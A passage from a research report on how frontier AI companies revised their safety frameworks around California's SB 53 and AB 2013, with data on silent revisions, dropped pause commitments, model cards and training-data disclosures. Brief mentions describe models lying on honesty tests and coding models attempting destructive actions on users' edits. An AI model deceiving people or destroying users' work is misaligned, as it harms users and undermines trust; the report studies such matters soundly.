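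According to Stelling and colleagues, neither company clearly justified these changes. xAI published its new version about six weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and Google DeepMind published its version one week before. Both companies could have been preparing for the Californian law or responding to the European duties that had begun on 2 August, but the texts alone don't show which.

### Following each promise between versions

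Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced individual promises from one version to the next and checked whether companies had told their readers about the changes. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that could be retrieved. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had never issued a second labelled version. The other seven companies supplied the twelve pairs of successive versions that Zhu compared, with 710 commitments in all. The procedure has five steps:

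1. List every commitment in the older version. Any statement that the company follows or will follow a practice counts, whether the verb is "must" or "may".
2. Find the passage in the newer version that deals with the same matter, and list any commitments that are new.
3. Decide whether each change is material. A material change alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly they are bound, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Mere rewording does not count.
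4. Record whether the commitment became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or a non-binding section, or is new. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weaker.
5. Read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement. The change is "announced" if this account alone would tell a reader what changed and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the account identifies the subject but not the direction or substance, and "silent" if the account does not identify it at all.

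The "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways, because partial announcements are hard to classify:

- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

For example, in February 2026 Microsoft revised its promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, changing the interval to at least every twelve months. This is a material weakening, because the reviews can now be half as frequent. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it had adjusted "the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", but not that reviews could become less frequent, so the change counts as partially announced. The revision contained 21 material changes, of which Microsoft announced 3, partially announced 5 and did not mention 13. Its strict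 rate is therefore (13 + 5) ÷ 21, or 86%, and its lenient rate is 13 ÷ 21, or 62%.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Across the other eight pairs, Zhu found 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. Longer accounts were not much more informative. Companies that listed their changes did slightly better than those that described them in prose, with strict rates of 61% and 70%, but with only eight pairs the difference could be chance.

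The study also found that 306 existing commitments changed materially across all twelve pairs, and 230 of them (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. This percentage leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added. If those additions and the other 76 changes all count as gains, gains outnumber losses by 249 to 230. Every change has equal weight in both counts, so deleting a promise to stop training a dangerous model counts the same as halving the frequency of a meeting.

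Language models did much of the coding, which is the study's main weakness. A Claude model made the first pass, and its developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study. Zhu, whose hypothesis was being tested, wrote the coding rules and decided the disputed cases, and no other person coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction. They agreed less on whether companies had announced the changes, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

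The results for direction are also more stable. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 77% to 75% and the strict silent rate fell from 67% to 64%, while the lenient silent rate fell from 53% to 30%.

This uncertainty affects Zhu's claim that companies are quieter about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, almost no difference. The claim therefore depends on the distinction between announced and partially announced changes, where the coders disagreed most.

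### Before and after SB 53 took effect

The table below lists Zhu's data by date. It omits only a revision of xAI's draft in February 2025, which contained a single material change.

| New version | Date | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
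| xAI | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| xAI | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |
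| Naver 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Zhu splits the pairs at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The share of changed existing commitments that were weakened fell from 78% before that date to 72% after it. The strict silent rate rose from 60% to 67%, although SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes. The European Code calls for a changelog that explains how and why a framework was revised. Neither requires a list of every altered commitment, which Zhu would like to make compulsory.

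The share of additions changed more, rising from 27% of all material changes before 2026 to 43% afterwards. But Meta accounts for 57 of the 121 later additions, and without Meta the later share is 32%. Naver's count of additions is too high because the only public English text of its earlier framework is a summary page.

These averages compare different sets of companies, because only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks both before and after the date. The share of changed commitments that were weakened rose from 82% to 93% at Anthropic and from 59% to 71% at xAI, but fell from 74% to 38% at Google DeepMind. A law that affected all three in the same way should have produced a more uniform pattern. The study therefore cannot show what SB 53 caused, as Zhu acknowledges.

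Microsoft cut its promised reviews from two a year to one, the minimum under both SB 53 and the European Code, and said it did so to match its regulatory obligations. Here the law weakened a voluntary promise by giving the company a less demanding standard to adopt. The promise was minor, but Microsoft's explanation is unusually direct evidence that the law caused the change.

The wording of xAI's framework also seems to reflect the law. Under the December 2025 version, published two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on one honesty test. In June 2026, about a month before European enforcement began, xAI replaced this limit with "systemic risk acceptance criteria". Systemic risk is the AI Act's term, so xAI was probably writing with the European rules in mind. The new criteria include no number, so outsiders will find it harder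 to tell whether xAI has met them.

### Anthropic's separate document for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. In the announcement, Anthropic described it as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a "voluntary safety policy" setting out what it considered best practice, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it. Anthropic also argued that the law ensured companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

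Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, objects to this arrangement. Gallagher says that the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that the detailed commitments are in the document California cannot enforce. Gallagher concludes that the AI company with the strongest reputation for safety treated the law "as an exercise in minimizing its commitments", and expects other companies to do the same.

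Anthropic says it has two documents because the law and the policy cover different things. In a footnote to the policy's next version, the company said it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most extreme harms, and deals with statutory definitions such as SB 53's elsewhere. The two documents do differ in scope. The compliance framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had no threshold, only a plan for continuing assessment. Version 2.2 also left out highly persuasive AI, which the company said it did not yet understand well enough to make commitments about.

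In March 2026 Anthropic added preliminary tiers for "harmful manipulation", a subject it had previously declined to cover, to the compliance framework. Manipulation is one of four risks that the European Code specifically tells signatories to assess, but it is outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The addition is therefore better evidence of legal influence than most of the revisions. But if Gallagher is right about the missing safeguards, the influence was on which risks Anthropic classifies, and the company promised little about what it would do.

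Anthropic could have covered the additional risks in the compliance framework and also repeated its existing commitments on biological weapons and AI research there, so the difference in scope does not explain why it left out its firmest promises. It did carry over at least one set of promises in shorter form. Version 2.2 described an independent check of the company's security risk assessments, an audit of a sample of its controls, and tests by expert attackers. Zhu traces these to a passage in the compliance framework under which security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

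Anthropic's compliance framework has kept changing even though it is legally binding. The company issued four versions between December 2025 and July 2026 and revised several danger thresholds. It said some of the revisions were meant to bring the framework into line with its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. When Zhu collected the texts, Anthropic had removed the first three versions from the site that hosts them, so readers could not check the company's published list of changes.

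### The end of the unilateral pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its voluntary policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Both versions refer to "ASL-3", the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which protects models against misuse and against theft by most criminals and other non-state attackers. The main clauses compare as follows:

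| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model before its security is adequate | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing model without adequate safeguards | Interim measures; if those fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights | No counterpart |
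| Safeguards for more dangerous future models | Anthropic will define them, and put them in place, before training or deploying such a model | Recommendations for the whole industry, plus a less demanding plan for Anthropic |
| Reports on risk | Summaries when Anthropic deploys a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |
| Outside review | Yearly review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | The same, plus public reviews of some Risk Reports |
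| Staff reports of violations | Anonymous channel to the officer responsible for the policy | A choice of recipients, and quarterly updates to the board |

In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic also made recommendations to the industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

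Anthropic withdrew the commitments that could have stopped training or taken a product off the market. It kept or extended those on reports, reviews and staff complaints, which take some money and staff time but do not delay a model. As theory predicts, the burdensome promises were dropped and the ones that were easy to keep remained.

Anthropic's old pause commitment was never absolute, and the company started to weaken it almost a year before California passed SB 53. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In 2023 the company had promised to pause whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced this promise with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", as Zhu records, and it did not mention the change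 in its account of the revision. Only narrower pause clauses, like the one in the table, remained until version 3.0 removed them.

Anthropic was much more open about version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) published a long explanation of *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* on the day of release, giving three main reasons:

- Tests had not produced clear answers. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
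- American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had made little progress on AI safety.
- The safeguards for the next danger levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND has judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

The company also wrote that it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that doing so would have undermined the policy's intent.

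Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, puts more weight on flaws in the original design. He argues that rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to the wrong actions and draw its safety staff away from more useful work. He thinks that if one company paused alone while the evidence was still ambiguous, the pause would probably look like a false alarm. He also says Anthropic is responsible for letting people believe its commitments were more binding than they were.

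Karnofsky and Anthropic both say the old policy had real effects. To meet the policy's ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as hard to misuse without something like the policy. If he is right, a voluntary promise changed a developer's behaviour without any law, which makes its removal more important. Both have an interest in the decision and defend it, but what they say about the old policy's effects counts against it.

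Gallagher draws the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone and that the remedy is to impose such requirements on every company. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, is more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It considers it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow, and it welcomes the Risk Reports, although they still rely mostly on Anthropic's own account. But it worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

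Zhu found that even Anthropic's long explanation of version 3.0 did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes, on a strict reading. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five smaller revisions, but not for this one. It explained the end of the pause commitment at length but did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the same structure, including the appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

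### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did

In July 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index, which rates AI companies, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, but the companies' own documents support much of the reviewers' conclusion.

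OpenAI was the first to revise its framework, in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. It allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI announced this change in its changelog, but did not announce that it had also replaced a promise to continue enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party testing.

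OpenAI has since adopted two documents, as Anthropic did. Zhu lists a separate Frontier Governance Framework, dated 28 May 2026, alongside the voluntary Preparedness Framework. Zhu lists no earlier one, so the Preparedness Framework was presumably OpenAI's legal framework for the first five months of SB 53. If so, OpenAI did not need a second document to comply when the law took effect. The company may have written one to prepare for European enforcement, which began about two months after 28 May.

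Google DeepMind and Meta each appear to use a single framework, because Zhu's collection contains no companion document for either. Google DeepMind added its comparison with competitors' risks in September 2025, but its next revision, in April 2026, strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

Meta rewrote its framework in April 2026 and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The prescribed response to a model with "high" risk changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Before deploying such a model, Meta must have strong evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level and withstand attacks. The old version also called for reducing such risks, so the practical difference may be smaller than the change in wording. Meta disclosed the change in its changelog and added 57 other commitments in the same revision.

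Meta was less open about changes to its framework before the law. In March 2025 it replaced the file containing its first framework without changing the version number. Zhu compared archived copies and found that one edit narrowed the framework from models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones to only those that exceed them. SB 53 would now require Meta to publish a justification for such an edit if it counted as material.

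### Legal exposure or competition

Legal exposure is a good explanation for Anthropic's two documents. The company wrote the compliance framework because of the law, published it just before the deadline and left out its most demanding promises. This fits the prediction that companies move demanding commitments out of documents that the law can enforce.

Legal exposure is a weaker explanation for the deletion of the pause commitment from the voluntary policy in February 2026. By then SB 53's duty to comply applied to the compliance framework, so the deletion removed little legal risk. The voluntary policy still carried some risk, because the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to the compliance framework. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since about early 2025, months before the law passed. OpenAI had introduced its own exception for competitors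 by April 2025.

The new clauses also suggest that competition was a motive for the changes. Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on which company is ahead and how careful its competitors are, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind both allow themselves to take competitors' conduct or risks into account. These conditions would protect a company from losing business while it waited, but not from California's Attorney General. The companies' public explanations don't mention avoiding liability, but that proves little, because a company would be unlikely to admit that it had dropped a promise for that reason. The clauses are better evidence because they determine when a company has to stop.

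A company may also withdraw a promise because it expects to have to keep it soon. In the earlier example, with no fine and a 30% chance that a model would cross the danger threshold, making a strong promise and then breaking it was worth $11 million to the developer. At a 90% chance, it is worth 20 − 0.9 × 30 = −$7 million, and the developer does better with a vague promise. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. As models approached those thresholds, the old promise would have become less attractive even if California had passed no law.

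Even if Anthropic had used the Responsible Scaling Policy as its legal framework, SB 53 would have allowed the change, because the company published the new version and its reasons on the same day.

Fear of enforcement was probably not the main reason Anthropic removed the pause commitment. Anthropic could have kept it in its voluntary policy, which it had set up two months earlier to sit outside the legal duty to comply.

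## Model cards and training-data disclosures before and after legal duties

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish model cards and safety frameworks, and another Californian law requires developers to summarise their training data. Before these laws, the leading developers published cards for most of their major models, but nearly all kept their training data secret. The training-data law is therefore the better test of whether a legal duty can make companies disclose what they would rather keep secret.

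### What developers wrote by choice

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined voluntary model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In October 2022 the site hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most users got at least some documentation. The researchers then used keywords to detect which standard sections each card contained:

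| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they had trained a model much more often than how well it worked or where it failed. The most popular models had more complete cards, but 61 of the top 100 had no section on limitations. Only 2% of cards had a section on environmental impact, and automated training tools had written 542 of those 639 sections, so the figure overstates how often developers reported carbon emissions themselves.

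*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller study, found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of 100 Hugging Face cards. The jump from 15% is not reliable evidence of progress, because the two studies chose and scored their cards differently. About four in five of the cards in the 2025 study had nothing on interpretability, meaning how a model arrives at its outputs.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

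Few developers on Hugging Face train models anywhere near SB 53's threshold. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more relevant because it scores the large companies, using 100 yes-or-no questions about what each has disclosed, from the sources of its training data to its policy on misuse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the third edition. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

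| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in transparency. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same between the last two editions, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others harder. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 by describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but the company had submitted a report in 2024 and did not in 2025.

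Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025. Meta submitted reports in both years and still lost 29 points, although the harder questions probably explain part of that drop.

The index also shows that public ranking can produce disclosures without a law. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. But participation was voluntary, and in 2025 only seven of the 23 companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report. Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

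The third edition is a useful baseline because it covers models that companies had released by about May 2025, before the new duties applied. The table shows how many questions six large American developers satisfied in four areas:

| Developer | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards in the model (of 5) | How it acquired training data (of 12) | Size and make-up of the data (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
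| OpenAI | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published capability test results for their models, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results attract customers, while publishing risk results may expose a company to lawsuits. Milgrom's salesman similarly volunteers favourable information.

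Google, Meta and xAI also did not name any outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. SB 53 now requires large developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This would be a new disclosure for these three companies, so their 2026 model cards are a good place to look for an effect of the law.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

Companies that normally published model cards did not always do so on time. In 2023 Google and OpenAI had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new public models. Several releases in 2025 nevertheless came with a late card or none:

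- OpenAI released deep research, an agent that compiles reports from the web, in early February and published its system card about three weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later.

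A large developer that did the same with a covered model today would violate SB 53. OpenAI's reason for omitting the GPT-4.1 card would no longer be enough, because the act defines a frontier model by training computation rather than the company's opinion. Google's reason might still work in some cases, because the act does not count giving others access to a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

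### Release documents under SB 53

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is an example of what an early adopter published under the new duty. OpenAI dated it 5 February 2026, the day it released the model and five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It covers the act's main items as follows:

| What SB 53 requires | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Intended uses and restrictions | The model is for coding tasks and not for general conversation |
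| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Assessments of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement |
| Results | "High" capability in biology and chemistry; treated as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution; below "High" in self-improvement |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Gryphon Scientific helped to write one biology test, and SecureBio supplied the questions for another |
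| Other steps under the framework | Safeguards meant to impede attackers while leaving the model useful to defenders |

The remaining disclosures required by SB 53, such as supported languages and contact details, are routine product information. Outside evaluators who help write a test have a smaller role than those who run one independently. But the act only requires companies to report the extent of evaluators' involvement, so a company can comply by reporting that it was slight.

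OpenAI reported the cybersecurity results in detail. The model passed the company's thresholds on all three tests, which no earlier model had done. It succeeded 90% of the time on a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, although OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. The company also acknowledged that its simulated networks lacked the defenders and monitoring an attacker would normally face.

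Little of this was a new type of disclosure. OpenAI had introduced its simulated-network test in the o3 model card in April 2025, and added scenarios to the test in the cards for GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. This fits the prediction that early adopters would publish about as much as before.

OpenAI also kept the subjects outside SB 53, which it might have cut if the legal duty had displaced voluntary effort. The card includes tests of whether the model produces prohibited content, which OpenAI said it reported partly "for consistency with our general practice". However, one card from the second month of the law is weak evidence of how model cards will change.

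No one appears to have systematically counted how many 2026 releases met the transparency-report duty, and doing so would be difficult. Whether SB 53 covers a model depends on how much computation was used to train it, but in 2025 only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed this figure for their final training runs. Neither is a leading frontier developer. Outsiders therefore usually have to estimate whether the law covers a model before they can check whether its developer complied.

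### California's training-data law

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, also took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies much more widely than SB 53. It sets no minimum company size and has no general exemption for models that anyone can download (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since January 2022, with a few exceptions for security, aviation and defence.

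Developers must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used, addressing twelve topics. These include:

- who owns or supplied the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- how the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
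- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

Industry opponents weakened the bill before it passed, much as they later weakened SB 53. Shen and colleagues describe how legislators changed the requirement from "a description" of the datasets to a high-level summary, and allowed developers to give the datasets' size in general ranges. The law also contains no penalties of its own. It would most likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the state can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs must show that the missing disclosure cost them money, and even then they cannot collect civil penalties.

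Several companies complied soon after the law took effect, with very different amounts of detail:

- OpenAI posted a short document covering its systems together. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. According to Popular AI, OpenAI also disclosed that it began collecting data around 2018.
- Google posted a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. It acknowledged that some datasets include personal information and that they "may include" copyrighted material.
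- Anthropic posted the most detailed document of the three. It tried to address every topic in the law and gave some information about how it acquires and processes data.
- xAI posted a disclosure that names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI. This is less certain, because the newsletter's link leads to a file named after xAI's safety framework.

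Shen and colleagues reviewed the documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and judge that none is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose whether its datasets include copyrighted material, and Google's statement that they "may include" it does not answer that. The transparency index's criteria had included disclosure of the five largest sources of each kind of data, whereas OpenAI and Google gave only categories.

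Still, the law more clearly caused publication here than it did with safety frameworks. The URL of OpenAI's page includes the California code section, and Anthropic named its document after the bill. In the 2025 index, neither company had earned any of the five points for the size and make-up of its data. AB 2013 evidently got them to publish documents on a subject they had mostly avoided, but it has had much less effect on how much they reveal.

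### xAI's challenge to the law

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In the complaint, which Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, the company argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It made three constitutional claims:

- The law compels xAI to speak, contrary to the First Amendment.
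- It takes the company's trade secrets without compensation, contrary to the Fifth.
- It is too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

xAI may have had other reasons for silence. Two publishers and a group of authors have filed three lawsuits alleging that the companies behind Grok used pirated books to train it, as Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports. A precise list of sources would help plaintiffs like these.

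Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block enforcement while the case continues. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely than political speech, and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, points out that he did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty to disclose remains in force.

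California's defence depends partly on how little the law requires. The state's lawyers told the appeals court that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a trade secret it would have to publish. Requiring a list of sources would make the law more useful to authors and artists, but it would also strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim. But the open-ended wording that protects companies' secrets also helps xAI argue that the law is vague. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends.

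Lawfare expects the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to influence how courts judge other AI transparency laws. A broad victory for xAI could invite a challenge to SB 53's framework and transparency-report duties, because SB 53 also compels companies to publish information.

### The European training-data summary

The European AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission issued a standard template in July 2025, and the duty began on 2 August that year. Providers must describe each kind of data they used, name large public datasets, and list the internet domains from which they collected the most content. Larger companies must list the top 10% of domains by volume. An author could check such a list for a particular site, which is not possible with a category like "publicly available information".

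The European rules also carry much larger fines than California's. If specific duties and serious penalties affect disclosure, a company should disclose more in its European summary than in its Californian one for the same model. The comparison would be unusually clean because the company, model and data would all be the same.

There is little evidence on how fully companies have completed the template. Providers have until August 2027 to publish a summary for models they released before August 2025, so a missing summary is not necessarily a violation. A fair count of violations would have to take each model's release date into account.

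### From disclosure to better conduct

Shen and colleagues argue that legislators tend to treat three separate steps as one. A law must require information that serves its purpose, companies must supply it accurately, and someone must then use it in a way that makes companies behave better. Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeds.

Neither California's AB 2013 nor the European law requires companies to let people query training data and get a yes or no. A person would need this to find out whether a company trained a model on their medical record or novel. A summary can reveal that a dataset contains personal information, but not whose.

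Shen and colleagues look at American food labels, which inspired both model cards and proposals for "nutrition facts" for AI. Federal regulators sampled products in 1994 and found that 48% had labels misstating their vitamin A and C content, but the agencies later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Regulators have no test for training data that is as reliable as laboratory testing is for food.

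A copyright case against Meta shows how much effort it can take to check a training-data disclosure. The company disclosed only nine issues of magazines, spanning 17 years, as training material. A federal judge told its lawyers that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The plaintiffs could press Meta on the number because they had already sued, an opportunity that ordinary readers of a public summary don't have.

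The third step requires readers who understand the disclosure and can switch to another product. If every good model uses copyrighted text, customers who object have no alternative. Companies may also change the label instead of the product. After the United States required allergen labels for sesame, more producers listed it as an ingredient because regulators were less likely to punish over-reporting than omission. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted works protects the company in a similar way.

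Shen and colleagues make a convincing case that these steps can fail, but they do not measure how often. Two of them, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also helped produce the transparency index, so the criticism applies to their own work too. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of a higher score on each of the index's questions is unclear.

The experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a better model card has any effect. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team compared these models' weekly downloads for three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%) and did not change significantly in the comparison group. In the other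 batch of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group.

The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This explanation is not very persuasive, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and should also have reduced downloads in the comparison group. The results are therefore mixed even on whether cards attract users. They provide no evidence about how developers build models, because all 42 models were finished before the researchers wrote the cards.

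Evidence that fuller cards change how companies build models is hard to find. The GPT-5.3-Codex card describes a change in training. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits, so it trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone, and created a test to measure the result. But OpenAI had a good commercial reason to do this, because customers do not want a coding tool to delete their work. Nothing suggests that it made the change because it would have to publish a card.

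A card can also affect a company's conduct by giving outsiders something to compare with its promises. The Midas Project relied on OpenAI's published "High" cybersecurity rating when it alleged that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. This can work even if customers never read the card or switch products, as long as a watchdog or regulator reads both the card and the framework.

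## How companies without a safety framework responded

California's SB 53 covers few true late adopters of safety frameworks. The leading American developers had all published some kind of framework before the act required one, and the best-known developers without one are in France and China, where the act has less reach. If a disclosure law mostly changes the companies that disclosed least, SB 53 should have affected the few late adopters it covers more than Anthropic or OpenAI.

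### Which companies had a framework, and when

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks published frameworks. METR (2025) listed twelve companies in March 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed the same twelve in December. Between those dates, SB 53's author, Senator Wiener, announced that the bill would include public disclosure duties (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, 9 July), and Governor Newsom signed the bill. By METR's count, the approaching law did not lead any company to publish its first framework in 2025.

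Twenty companies had made the Seoul pledge by then. Of the eight besides the twelve, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

The table lists nine developers that were late or less prominent adopters, plus Cohere, a Canadian developer included for comparison with Mistral. It is often unclear whether SB 53 covers a company, because most developers do not disclose how much computation they use for training.

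| Company | Before Newsom signed SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Latest known position in 2026 | EU Code of Practice | Does SB 53 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | New version dated 30 December | Rewritten on 30 June | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Yes, by its own account |
| Meta | Published by March 2025, revised in July | Unchanged | Replaced in April | Declined | Probably |
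| Microsoft | Published by March 2025 | Unchanged | Revised in February | Signed | Revenue high enough, computation undisclosed |
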